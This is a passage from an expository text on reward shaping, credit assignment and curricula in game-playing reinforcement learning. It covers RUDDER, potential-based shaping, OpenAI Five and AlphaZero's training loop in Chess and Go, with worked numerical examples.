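The results on 52 Atari games were more mixed. Adding RUDDER to a policy-gradient program sped up learning on 32 games and slowed it on 20. It raised final scores on 29 and lowered them on 23. It helped most in games with long delays, such as *Bowling*, where it moved the reward to the actions that steered the ball into the pins. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that the extra network takes time to train, has trouble with very long sequences and may introduce misleading rewards. In Chess, predicting the result from the moves so far amounts to evaluating the position, so RUDDER would still have to learn the hardest part of the game.

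*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several later methods. The simplest spreads the return equally over every step, so a good move stands out only because it occurs more often in successful episodes. Another fits rewards to the return using a random sample of steps, which is somewhat less accurate but takes less computation. Some newer methods use a language model to divide the return among the steps.

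### How much a good shaping reward can save

In 2003, Laud and DeJong introduced the reward horizon, roughly the number of decisions an agent must look ahead before the rewards reliably separate good choices from bad ones. Shaping can shorten this horizon without shortening the game. In the earlier chain of five states, an agent at s0 had to look four moves ahead to see any reward. With V* as the potential, it had to look only one.

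The agent benefits fully only if it knows that it can stop looking so far ahead. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent with potential-based rewards and the original discount factor still tries to account for everything that follows a move. Their method therefore changes the discount factor too. If h(s) is a guess at V* and m is a number between 0 and 1, the agent trains on the reward

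r + (1 − m)γh(s')

with a discount factor of mγ. When m is 1, this is the original task. When m is 0, the agent looks one move ahead and relies on h for everything after that. A common measure of how far ahead an agent looks is 1 divided by (1 − the discount factor). With γ at 0.99 this comes to 100 steps, and setting m to 0.9 reduces it to about 9. During training, m rises toward 1, so the agent depends less and less on the guess.

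Cheng and colleagues prove that the agent's shortfall from the best possible return has two parts. One part comes from not yet having solved the shortened task, which takes less experience than solving the original. The other comes from errors in h, and it disappears if h equals V* or differs from it only by a constant. If h is within ε of V* in every state, this second part is at most

((1 − mγ) / (1 − γ))² × ε

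With the numbers above, the limit is about 119ε. In the worst case, an error of 0.01 in judging positions could therefore reduce the agent's return by more than the value of a win, which is 1. The agent would usually do much better than that, but shortening the horizon is dangerous if the guide is unreliable and the horizon is never lengthened again.

The guess doesn't have to come from a strong player. In an example with ten states, Cheng and colleagues used the values of a random policy as h. These worked better than the values of a short-sighted policy, even though that policy scored higher from the starting state. The random policy's values followed the same trend as V*, and with them the agent could find the best policy with m at 0.5.

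Cheng and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated robot arm that lost a point for every step until it reached a target. With a guess based on distance, their agent learned much faster than a standard algorithm, which struggled both with and without potential-based shaping. In four tasks with frequent rewards, they estimated h from the records of earlier policies. Their method was again generally faster, though it gained little in one task and may have settled on a worse policy in another. The standard algorithm did worse with potential-based shaping than without it. They attribute this to shaping changing the scale of the rewards, to which the algorithm is sensitive, and not shortening the horizon.

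A guide to V* can also reduce how much of a task the agent has to explore. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, give the example of a maze in which the agent starts in the middle. Without a hint it has to search both sides, but a rough guide can rule out one of them. They assume a guide Ṽ with

Ṽ(s) ≤ V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

for some number β of at least 1. The guide may be wrong, but multiplying it by β gives an upper limit on the true value. Suppose the present state is worth 0.8, and one move leads to a state where Ṽ is 0.3. If β is 2, that state is worth at most 0.6. Once the agent has learned enough about its alternatives, it can discard the move, along with every state it could reach only through moves of this kind. If β is 3, the limit is 0.9 and the agent has to keep exploring.

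Gupta and colleagues prove that the amount of experience needed to learn then depends mainly on the number of states the guide doesn't rule out, which may be a small fraction of the total. Their proof covers a particular algorithm that uses the guide to set exploration bonuses and cap value estimates, not an agent that simply receives an added reward. In their simulations, the guide greatly sped up learning in a maze with a long irrelevant corridor but helped much less in a single corridor, where all exploration led toward the goal anyway. Moderate errors in the guide made little difference, but large ones slowed learning. By the same reasoning, a Chess evaluation that reliably identified lost positions could greatly reduce exploration even if it couldn't rank the good moves.

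### Reaching the first reward

RUDDER has no reward to redistribute if every game ends without a result, and more patient learning from results doesn't help either. The superhuman Generals.io agent ran into this problem because it was trained on wins and losses alone. Training failed when the two generals started at least 17 steps apart, as the rules require.

They solved it with a curriculum, a series of tasks of increasing difficulty. At first the generals started 2 to 6 steps apart, close enough for a beginner to capture one by accident. The distance then increased to 4–8, 6–13, 11–17 and finally 17–28 steps. The agent moved to the next stage once it won at least 60 percent of 512 test games against an opponent that moved randomly.

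The curriculum did not change the reward, but it used human knowledge of what makes the game easier. The agent is therefore good evidence that a program can master a 730-turn game without intermediate rewards, though it is not evidence that wins and losses on the full-size map would have been enough from the start.

### Faster learning or stronger play

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but training usually stops before an agent finds that policy. Shaping could therefore affect the agent's final strength as well as how fast it learns. Results from long games suggest that shaping mainly speeds up learning, though they don't rule out a lasting effect on strength.

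In their comparison of shaped and unshaped training, the developers of the superhuman Generals.io agent used a potential based on how far ahead a player is in army and land:

Φ = 0.3 × clip(log(a/a') / log 1.6) + 0.3 × clip(log(l/l') / log 1.3)

Here a and l are the player's army and land, a' and l' are the opponent's, and "clip" keeps each fraction between −1 and 1. A player with 25 percent more army and 10 percent more land has a potential of about 0.25. The maximum potential is 0.6, compared with a reward of 1 for winning. The potential drops to zero at the end of the game, and there is no discounting, so the extra rewards cancel exactly.

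Each of the four shaped runs had a paired unshaped run with the same random seed. For the first 1,500 rounds of training, the shaped agents were behind on average. Between 2,500 and 6,000 rounds, the shaped agent was ahead in every pair. At 24 hours, or about 5,000 rounds, the shaped agents led by an average of 150 Elo points and won 75 percent of games against the unshaped agents. At 48 hours, their average lead had fallen to 90 points and they won 65 percent.

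After 48 hours, the shaped agent led by 152 and 219 points in two of the four pairs, while the agents were nearly level in the other two, with differences of +2 and −1 points. With so few pairs and such a wide spread, the standard error of the average lead is about 55 points. The true lead at that stage could plausibly be zero, or as large as it was after 24 hours.

There is still a good reason to expect the lead to shrink. Shaping lowers the value of every state by its potential, so a shaped agent's estimates should settle at V(s) − Φ(s), where V(s) is the value without shaping. When the agent makes a move, it adds the shaping reward to the change in its estimate:

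[Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + [(V(s') − Φ(s')) − (V(s) − Φ(s))] = V(s') − V(s)

An unshaped agent would see the same change. Once both agents have accurate estimates, they give the same move the same credit, so shaping helps only while the estimates are poor. A lasting difference would have to come from habits the agents learned earlier, or from estimates that never became accurate.

Such habits may explain why shaping helped the earlier Generals.io agent so much. Its developers reported that without shaping, self-play settled on an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit. The shaped agent, which also learned from expert games, reached the top 25 on the public ranking. The newer agent, trained without shaping, finished first in ten weekly rankings in a row. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and won 22 of 23 games against the earlier agent. But the two agents also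 differed in network and training method, so these results don't show that shaping made the earlier one weaker.

For the newer agent, the two rewards were compared only at a smaller scale. Each run had two days on one graphics processor, with a smaller network and smaller boards, while the final agent trained for seven days on four. A shaped agent with the full resources might have reached the final agent's level sooner or become stronger. All eight runs also used the curriculum, so the comparison can't show whether shaping could have replaced it.

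OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team game *Dota 2* in 2019, is an older example of success with hand-designed rewards. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game, compared with about 80 moves in Chess and 150 in Go. The researchers added rewards for events such as collecting resources and characters dying, and subtracted the rewards the opposing team earned. They chose these events at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game and made only minor changes later.

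With a discount factor of 0.9993, the agent looked about three minutes ahead, and a win 20,000 steps away counted for less than a millionth of its value. The final result could hardly influence the opening directly, so learning the opening depended largely on these extra rewards. When the researchers extended a trained agent's horizon to between 6 and 12 minutes, it won more games. Their method could therefore assign credit across thousands of decisions, although it still had the help of the extra rewards.

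Berner and colleagues say the extra rewards were important for successful training and suspect that they influenced the agent's style of play. Because OpenAI Five trained with these rewards throughout, its victory doesn't show how strong it could have become with rewards for wins and losses alone.

Hand-designed rewards assume that the designer can recognize progress. In *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, Liu, Che and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of positions and counted how often the one with the higher current score led to the worse final result. This happened in 26 percent of pairs in Freeciv, a game in which players build empires over many turns. The figure was 16 percent in Chess, where the score was the balance of pieces, and 39 percent in Go on a small board, where the score was the area each side held.

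To build a reward for Freeciv from later outcomes, researchers saved positions, had the game's built-in players finish each one eight times, and averaged the final scores. They then trained a language model on these results and on the agent's own games to judge which of two positions would end better. On pairs where the current score was misleading, the trained model picked the correct position 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 26 to 34 percent for leading general-purpose models.

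Liu and colleagues calculated each position's potential by having the judge compare it with four reference positions whose final scores they knew. For example, if the references had ended with 10, 20, 30 and 40 points and the judge gave the position even odds against them on average, its potential was 25. They then used the changes in this potential in place of the agent's own value estimates in generalized advantage estimation, with λ at 0.9. Because λ was below 1, the changes didn't cancel completely, so the usual guarantee of policy invariance didn't apply and an error by the judge could steer the agent toward worse play.

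Liu and colleagues trained the player, another language model, in four phases. The first phase started with only 20 turns left, and later phases started earlier until the model played the full game of 120 turns, much as the Generals.io agent began close to its target. The table shows how many points each reward added to the final score in each phase, averaged over three runs.

| Reward | 20 turns left | 40 turns left | 80 turns left | Full game |
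|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 0.53 | 7.11 | 5.04 | 2.87 |
| Current score | 2.72 | 3.68 | 0.83 | 4.87 |
| Trained judge | 0.62 | 3.61 | 8.94 | 2.77 |
| Current score early, judge later | – | – | – | 5.21 |
| Final score early, judge later | – | – | – | 5.15 |

The judge helped most with 80 turns left, when misleading scores were still common and it could already distinguish good positions from bad. It helped little in the opening of a full game. Between turns 10 and 29, its ranking of positions correlated with their final scores at only about 0.1, compared with about 0.35 for the current score. Liu and colleagues therefore combined the rewards, switching to the judge around turn 35.

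The finished agents, however, were nearly equal in strength. Over full games, the agent trained on the final score alone averaged 23.21 points and the one trained on the current score 23.29. The better of the two combinations reached 23.35, and the agent trained with the judge throughout reached only 21.30. The model scored 7.38 before training, so all of the rewards worked, but the judge brought no clear advantage in full games. Each agent trained for the same 12 rounds per phase, so the agents without the judge did not catch up by training longer. To obtain the judge, Liu and colleagues also had to replay many saved positions and train a second language model.

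## Context-dependent reward: why captures and territory have no fixed worth

Liu, Che and colleagues found that counting pieces in Chess or area in Go sometimes favors the position that leads to the worse result. Delay alone doesn't explain these errors. A captured piece or territory can help a player in one position and hurt in another, but a simple count gives it the same value in both.

An event such as the capture of a knight can happen in many positions. Its worth in each one is the player's chance of winning after the capture, minus the chance after the best other move. The event is fully context-dependent if this difference is positive in some positions and negative in others. If only the size of the difference varies, a fixed bonus may be too large or too small but still has the right sign. Picking up the key in the locked-door task is an example of this second case, since it rarely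 does harm.

If a capture helps in some positions and hurts in others, no fixed bonus for it can be right in all of them. Suppose capturing a knight raises the chance of winning by 30 percentage points in eight positions out of ten and lowers it by 60 points in the other two. The average effect is a gain of 12 points, so a designer who fits one bonus to all ten positions will choose a positive one, which encourages the capture even in the two positions where it hurts.

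The designer can narrow the rewarded event, for instance to capturing a knight that no other piece defends, and then to doing so without exposing the king. Each condition removes some exceptions but makes the rule harder to write. With enough conditions, the rule has to describe the whole position, as V* does. Context dependence is therefore a property of how the designer describes the event. To test for it, we can keep the description fixed, vary the rest of the position, and check whether the event's effect on the result changes sign.

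In their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise rewarding a Chess program only for winning, and not for subgoals such as taking pieces or controlling the center, because it might otherwise learn to collect pieces while losing games. They argue that the reward should specify what the program has to achieve, and that knowledge about how to achieve it belongs in the initial policy or the initial value estimates. Wiewiora proved that potential-based shaping in Q-learning is equivalent to setting those initial estimates, so the warning applies to plain bonuses but not to every kind of shaping.

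### A queen sacrifice in numbers

Suppose a win is worth 1 and a draw 0, and the designer adds 0.1 for each point of material gained and subtracts 0.1 for each point lost. A queen counts as nine points and a rook as five. From a position with equal material, the agent can choose between two lines. In line A it gives up its queen and then checkmates. In line B it wins a rook, but the game ends in a draw.

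| Reward | Line | When material changes | On the last move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result only | A: queen sacrifice, win | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Result only | B: extra rook, draw | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain bonus | A: queen sacrifice, win | −0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Plain bonus | B: extra rook, draw | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Potential-based | A: queen sacrifice, win | −0.9 | 1.9 | 1 |
| Potential-based | B: extra rook, draw | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

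With the plain bonus, the agent earns more reward by drawing than by winning. A smaller bonus would fix this example. If each point of material is worth c, line A earns 1 − 9c and line B earns 5c, so the win earns more when c is below 1/14, or about 0.07. But an agent usually has to choose between moves with different chances of winning. Suppose c is 0.01, one move wins 62 percent of the time and otherwise draws, and another wins a rook but only 58 percent of the games. The first move has an expected reward of 0.62 and the second 0.58 + 0.05 = 0.63, so the agent still picks the worse move.

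The potential-based version uses the same material count as its potential, with gamma set to 1 and the final potential set to zero. The extra rewards cancel over the game, so the win is again worth 1 more than the draw.

The agent may still prefer the wrong move at first. Suppose it rates a move by adding the immediate reward to the estimated value of the resulting position, and each line ends on its next move. If all the estimates start at zero, the agent rates the sacrifice at −0.9 and the rook capture at 0.5, so it will rarely try the sacrifice. If it shifts an estimate a tenth of the way toward the outcome each time, it has to play the sacrifice and mate seven times before it rates line A above line B, even if it already knows that B is only a draw. Without shaping, one mate would be enough. An agent that learns from complete returns avoids this problem because it learns from the sum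 of the −0.9 for the sacrifice and the 1.9 for the mate, which is 1.

A beginner is sometimes right to keep the queen even when sacrificing it would allow a forced mate. Suppose the mate requires two exact moves after the sacrifice, and the beginner picks at random from 30 legal moves each time. It finds the mate once in 900 attempts on average and otherwise plays on without a queen, which lowers its chance of winning. The worth of an event therefore depends on the player's policy as well as the position. A material bonus may suit a weak player but become misleading as the player improves.

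### What a stone is worth in Go

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to control more of the board than their opponent. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Captures are therefore easy to detect, but their value depends on the state of the surrounding stones.

The worth of a capture depends partly on what players call life and death. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. A group that can't make two eyes is usually dead, even while its stones are still on the board. Capturing dead stones often gains almost nothing, since they will come off at the end of the game anyway. But capturing a single stone that separates two weak groups may save both.

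Stones also influence empty areas of the board. A wall of stones facing the center may enclose no territory at first, but it can help its owner in a fight thirty moves later. A player who takes a few safe points in the corner and lets the opponent build such a wall in exchange is ahead in territory but may still be losing the game.

Go's ko rule can make distant stones matter to each other. In some positions, two players could capture and recapture single stones forever. The rule prevents this by forbidding an immediate recapture that would repeat the position. The player must first move somewhere else, preferably making a threat that the opponent has to answer. One captured stone can then decide whether a group of twenty survives, and a stone in a far corner may be valuable only because it makes a threat possible.

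### Winning by more and winning more often

The final score in Go can also mislead an agent, even though all these questions are settled by then, because a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty. Suppose a cautious move wins by 0.5 points in 95 percent of games and loses by 10.5 in the rest, for an average margin of −0.05. A risky move wins by 20.5 points in 60 percent of games and loses by 10.5 in the rest, for an average of 8.1. An agent that maximizes its average margin chooses the risky move and loses eight times as often.

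Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022), in *Leela Zero Score*, trained a Go program on the score difference alone. This replaces the task's reward instead of adding to it, so it isn't strictly shaping, but it tests whether points are a good guide to winning. They used a 9-by-9 board and divided the score difference by 81. Turning a half-point loss into a half-point win therefore changed the reward by only about 0.012, the same as adding a point to a twenty-point lead.

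The program played 2,000 games against itself in each training cycle. A new version replaced the old one if it won at least 55 percent of 400 games, regardless of the margins. Training stopped after 1.4 million games, when 40 cycles in a row had passed without a replacement. The final program won 48 percent of its games against a 3,000-Elo version of SAI, a Go program trained on wins and losses. It won only 15.5 percent against a version rated about 3,500, and SAI's training had produced even stronger versions.

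The program also lost 14 of 15 games against one of the researchers, a strong amateur, despite having a clear advantage in several. It didn't seem to sacrifice a few stones for a better result, or to account for such sacrifices by its opponent. In balanced positions it often played for a larger lead when a narrow win was available, and lost. We would expect these faults from the reward, but the evidence comes from a single training run. SAI also differed from the program in more than its reward, so the gap in strength doesn't isolate the effect of the margin.

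Ignoring the margin also has a drawback. Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric*, point out that AlphaZero, which learned from results alone, often makes slack moves when it is winning and occasionally loses its advantage. They compared several rewards in a small game played with two chess kings on a board three squares wide and nine long. A player wins by capturing the other king or reaching the far end, and the game is a draw after 180 turns. Here the margin was how quickly a player won. One reward was 1 for any win and −1 for any loss. Another fell steadily from 1 for an immediate win toward 0 at the turn limit, so a win in 11 turns earned about 0.94 and one in 15 turns about 0.92. A third compared each result with the agent's recent training games and was higher the more of those games had ended worse for its side.

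After every 25 training games, each agent played 18 games against a perfect player. The agents trained only on wins and losses were slow to unlearn moves that let the game time out, and they never learned to resist as long as possible in lost positions. Agents trained with the hand-tuned speed reward soon played perfectly. The agent with the rank-based reward started slowly because it had no earlier games to compare with, but then learned quickly. Schmidt and colleagues scored all the agents with the hand-tuned reward, which favors the agents trained on it, though turning a win into a draw is a failure however the agents are scored.

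Rewarding speed in the king game caused less trouble than rewarding points did in 9-by-9 Go. A typical win earned about 0.9 and a typical loss about −0.9, so the result still determined most of the reward. A player racing for the far end also has less reason to take risks for a faster win than a Go player has for a bigger one. KataGo, a later Go program, puts winning first and uses the score margin as a secondary aim.

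### Experiments with hand-made rewards

The experiments so far changed the reward at the end of the game, but researchers have also tried rewards during play, mostly in smaller board games. In *Solving Royal Game of Ur Using Reinforcement Learning*, Malhotra and Malik (2022) trained agents on an ancient dice race game in which landing on an opposing piece captures it and sends it back to the start. They first gave a reward of 1 for winning, but learning took too many games. They then gave 100 for a win, 10 for a capture and 20 for reaching a safe square in the contested middle row, and subtracted 1 for other steps in that row.

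After 100,000 training games on a simplified version with four pieces each, the agents played 100 games against an opponent that moved at random. The three learning methods won 60, 55 and 54 games. Chance alone typically shifts such a score by about 5 games, so two of the three agents may have been no better than the random player. Malhotra and Malik give no test results for the agents trained only on wins, so we can't tell how much the extra rewards helped. The rewards were also flawed, because an agent earned 80 points if all four pieces stopped on the safe square once, whether or not it won the game. A capture always earned 10 points, although losing a piece near the finish sets the opponent back far more than losing one that has just set out.

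In *On Measuring the Impact of Human Actions in the Machine Learning*, Kalles compared different sizes of such rewards in a game where players try to move a pawn into the opposite corner. A pawn that can't move is lost, and a player with no pawns left loses the game. Every agent received 100 for a win and −100 for a loss. One version added a reward between −1 and 1 based on the difference in pawns. Another kept that reward and added 2 for being one move from winning and −2 for being one move from losing. In the last version, the reward for pawns ranged from −100 to 100.

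Each version trained for 50,000 games of self-play, with ten games against a person after every 10,000. The results with the small pawn reward were highly irregular. With the large reward, White needed more and more moves to win, which Kalles took as a sign that Black was improving. Kalles concluded that a reward for pawns should match their expected effect on the outcome of the game.

Material reward seems to have helped here, unlike in the queen sacrifice, where a large material reward led the agent to prefer a draw. In Kalles's game, running out of pawns loses outright, and a player who loses many pawns without taking any is probably about to lose. The agents were also weak, so they had little use for sacrifices. But each reward had only one training run, and the agents weren't tested against a common opponent, so even the improvement is uncertain.

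Student researchers found much larger effects in Quarto, which uses a 4-by-4 board and sixteen pieces that differ in four ways, such as height and color. A player wins by completing a line of four pieces that share a feature, but the opponent chooses which piece the player places. The students gave 10 points for a win and −10 for a loss. They added 2 points for creating a line of three and 2 for blocking one, and subtracted 10 for handing the opponent a winning piece. A further penalty discouraged long games.

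The agents trained for a million steps against a random opponent. They won 78.6 percent of their test games with the extra rewards, and 50.3 percent when they learned from results alone. With self-play, the figures were 98.6 and 27.7 percent. The second comparison is less impressive than it looks, because an agent that wins so few games against random play has failed to learn at all. Beating a random opponent also doesn't show that an agent could beat a good one.

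The students' rewards had very different effects. Handing over a winning piece is a mistake in almost any position, because the opponent can win with it on the next move. The best agent did this 0.03 times per game, compared with 1.40 times for the self-play agent trained on results alone. A line of three is a less reliable sign of advantage, because it helps whichever player next receives a piece that completes it. The best agent created only 0.19 such lines per game, while the much weaker agent created 1.25. In an earlier version, the students gave 6 points for creating a line of three and 7 for blocking one. The agent's reward kept rising even as its win rate fell from a peak of about 75 percent, because it prolonged games to create and block more lines when it could have won directly.

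Penalties can cause similar problems. In the wargame studied in *MiniHedgemony Asymmetric Reward Structures in Self Play Wargames*, agents improved steadily for about 50 generations with rewards based directly on the game's rules. Extra penalties for losses and for acting made them passive, and many of their games ran out of time. A good attack may require losses, just as a checkmate may require giving up the queen.

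The value of moving forward can also depend on the position. In Chinese Checkers, players race their pieces across the board by stepping or by hopping over other pieces, and there are no captures. In *Towards Understanding Chinese Checkers with Heuristics, Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2019) built a simple program that always moved as far forward as possible. It played reasonably well in many positions but could hardly beat an experienced human. In one position, the opponent was at most five moves from winning. Moving forward lost the game, but moving one piece backward let another hop over it and won in four moves.

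The researchers still made use of the rule by training a neural network to play by it before continuing with self-play based on final results. The resulting program was significantly stronger than one that learned by self-play from scratch. This is close to what Sutton and Barto recommend, since the knowledge went into the initial policy and the later reward came from the game itself.

### How AlphaZero came to value material

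AlphaZero received no reward for captures, so its training shows when a program discovers the value of material without help. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues examined saved versions of its neural network from a training run of a million steps. They gave each version 100,000 positions from human games and recorded its estimate of each result. They then found the weights for pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens that best predicted these estimates from the difference in piece counts. After 128,000 steps, the weights were close to the values taught to beginners.

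McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the estimates from six broader measures from Stockfish, a Chess program with a hand-written evaluation. Material began to matter first, after about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) became important from about 32,000 steps. Control of space began to matter late and had little weight.

Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik judged the same period from samples of 100 games between successive versions, before seeing the other results. He thought the version from step 16,000 evaluated material only crudely and lost pieces in bad exchanges. By step 32,000 the program evaluated material well, but it underestimated the attacks and long-term sacrifices of the version from step 64,000. The version from step 128,000 predicted more accurately which attacks would work. It sometimes accepted the pieces its opponent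 sacrificed, defended well and won with the extra material.

AlphaZero therefore needed much more than a good grasp of material to play well. In 1,000 games from sharp, tactical openings, the version from training step 64,000 beat the one from step 32,000 by an estimated 365 Elo points, and the version from step 128,000 gained another 152. In quieter openings, the gains were 343 and 123 points. A fixed bonus for captures would have taught AlphaZero something it learned in the first few percent of its training, and much of its later progress involved exceptions to that lesson.

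The saving could matter more to a small laboratory. Each training step used 4,096 positions, so AlphaZero had processed about 65 million positions by the time material began to matter. A laboratory that can train on only slightly more positions than that might gain a lot by giving its program the value of a queen at the start.

These methods measure how closely AlphaZero's estimates follow material, not how the network arrives at them. McGrath and colleagues state that they found correlations, not causes, and that the timing depends on their training setup. They also trained simple models to recover Stockfish's measures from the network's internal activity. In well-trained versions of the network, the difference in piece counts was easier to recover from the early layers than from the later ones. They suggest that the network uses such information as a step toward its evaluation, then discards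 it or stores it in a more complicated form.

### Fixed piece values with search

Fixed piece values have also worked very well in Chess programs. In 1950, Claude Shannon proposed an evaluation that gave a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, with small adjustments for weak pawns and mobility. The program would look several moves ahead, evaluate the positions it reached and choose the move that led to the best position it could force. Later programs combined much faster search with more detailed evaluations. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025) dates superhuman Chess to Deep Blue's matches against Garry Kasparov in the 1990s and notes that the early programs relied on human knowledge.

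Search makes up for much of the context that piece values leave out. A program that sees a queen sacrifice leading to checkmate will give up the queen, because Shannon's evaluation puts the king at 200 points. If the mate lies one move beyond its search, the same program will take a rook instead. The values of the queen and rook are equally crude in both cases, but they decide the move only when the program can't see the mate.

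McGrath and colleagues found a similar effect when they predicted Stockfish's evaluation from AlphaZero's internal activity. Among the positions with the largest errors, there were twelve where their prediction favored White more than Stockfish's evaluation did. In all twelve, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of a queen exchange. A piece count is badly misleading at that point because one side has captured and the other hasn't yet recaptured. This is acceptable in Stockfish's evaluation because Stockfish searches further whenever an exchange is under way. A learner that receives the same count as a reward, and doesn't search, gets nine points for the first queen, and the recapture affects its reward only a move later.

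## How programs learn Chess and Go from the result alone

Search can make up for a crude piece count while a Chess program is playing, but it doesn't improve the count itself. AlphaZero also learns from its searches. It starts with the rules of the game and random play, and improves both its choice of moves and its evaluation of positions by playing against itself. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) gives the reward for Chess as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or any position before the end, with no discounting.

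### The training loop

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position s and produces two outputs. The policy output, p, gives each legal move a probability. The value output, v, is a number from −1 to 1 that estimates the result for the player whose turn it is. The network starts with random settings, so at first neither output is useful.

Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used 800 simulations per move during training. Each simulation starts at the present position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet. At each step it takes the move with the highest total of

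Q(s, a) + C × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the average evaluation of the positions that simulations have reached through move a from position s, and P(s, a) is the network's probability for that move. N(s) is the number of visits to s, N(s, a) is the number of times simulations have tried a there, and C sets how much the search explores. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the program includes that evaluation in the average for each move that led there.

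Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.9 and move B 0.1, and C is 1. After 100 simulations, the search has tried A 80 times with an average evaluation of 0.1, and B 20 times with an average of 0.3. Move A's total is 0.1 + 0.9 × 10/81, or about 0.21. Move B's is 0.3 + 0.1 × 10/21, or about 0.35, so the next simulation tries B. If the averages stay the same, B will have about 676 of the 800 visits by the end of the search. The shares are then 0.155 for A and 0.845 for B, nearly the reverse of the network's probabilities.

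These shares, written π, are the training target for the policy output. They also determine the move: early in a game the program picks at random in proportion to the visits, and later it plays the most visited move. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is 1, 0 or −1 for the player to move. This becomes the value target for every position in the game. The program then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

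(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value output. If v was 0.1 and the player went on to win, this term is 0.81. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the visit shares. In the example, this term is about 1.96 before training, and it would fall to 0.43 if the network learned to give A a probability of 0.155 and B a probability of 0.845. The last term keeps the network's internal settings, θ, from growing too large. The improved network then guides the searches in the next games.

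### Frequent feedback from a single result

AlphaZero runs a search before each move, so a 200-move game of Go gives it 200 searches to learn from as well as the final result. Each search provides a target probability for every legal move in the position. A program that credits every move with the final result also reinforces the winner's mistakes. In AlphaZero, a move that scores poorly in the search gets a low target even if the player who chose it goes on to win.

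These corrections help only if the search plays better than the network does alone. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured this difference for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that AlphaZero generalized. The finished program was rated 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 when it played the network's most probable move without searching. For Chess, Zahavy and colleagues put the difference at about 1,000 Elo points. Even late in training, then, the network can still learn from the search, because the two together play much better than the network alone.

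AlphaZero's value output v guides its choice of moves in much the same way as a potential function would. If a designer used v as the potential, with no discounting, the shaping reward for a move from s to s' would be v(s') − v(s), with both values taken from the same player's side. Since v(s) is the same for every move, this reward ranks moves by v(s'). A search that looked one move ahead would give the same ranking, and a deeper search also takes the opponent's replies into account. AlphaZero therefore learns what a shaping function would otherwise have to supply, and with perfect learning v would become V*, the ideal potential. However, it never receives a change in v as a reward. An error in v can mislead its searches for a while, but training on later results can correct it, whereas an error in a fixed bonus for captures remains.

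At the start of training, the network's value output is not useful for search. The first reliable information comes from finished games and from simulations that reach the end of a game, which the program scores by the rules. We therefore expect the value output to become accurate first for positions near the end of the game. A search from a few moves earlier can then reach positions that the network already evaluates well, and good estimates spread backward to earlier positions.

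After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero concentrated on capturing stones, much like a human beginner. After 19 hours, its games showed the basics of life and death, influence and territory. So it first overvalued captures, although nobody had rewarded them, and then learned when they mattered. It understood ladders, simple sequences of repeated capture threats that can run across the whole board, only much later in training, although they are among the first things human players learn.

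*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) reports 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, of which AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. In several games, AlphaZero sacrificed pieces for a long-term advantage. All the independent training runs reached similar strength, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky run.

Earlier Chess programs also learned from search, but they used features that people had designed. The 2017 AlphaZero paper describes one called Meep, which started with random weights for its features and played against itself. After each search, it updated its evaluation of every position in the search tree. It later beat international masters in 13 of 15 games. AlphaZero improved on this approach by learning without hand-designed features.

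### What the method needs and what it costs

The search needs exact rules. AlphaZero uses them to work out the position after each simulated move, recognize the end of a game and score it. Simulation also has to be fast, because every real move requires hundreds of simulated ones. In training, a search of 800 simulations took about 40 milliseconds in Chess and 200 in Go. Finally, every game needs a clear result. Silver and colleagues stopped Chess games that went on too long and counted them as draws, so even an untrained program's aimless games had a score.

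Chess and Go meet all these conditions. In a game with hidden information, the program doesn't have the full position to search from, and the superhuman Generals.io agent learned without search. A conversation is even harder to simulate, because no rule determines what the other person will say next.

Even where the conditions hold, the method takes a lot of computation. For Chess, AlphaZero played 44 million training games in nine hours on 5,000 TPUs, Google's specialized chips. If the games averaged 80 moves, this required nearly 3 trillion simulations. Training for Go took 13 days in the final version of the work. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that generating the Go games took roughly 1.5 million TPU-hours. The earlier AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in a three-day run and 29 million in a 40-day run.

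How much less computing would a program need if its designer gave it a measure of progress or some other information about the game?

### KataGo's extra predictions

The search gives the policy output frequent feedback, but the value output still gets very little. In a 200-move Go game, every position has the same training target, the game's winner. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, calls this "one noisy binary result per entire game". Long searches make the shortage worse because they leave time for fewer games.

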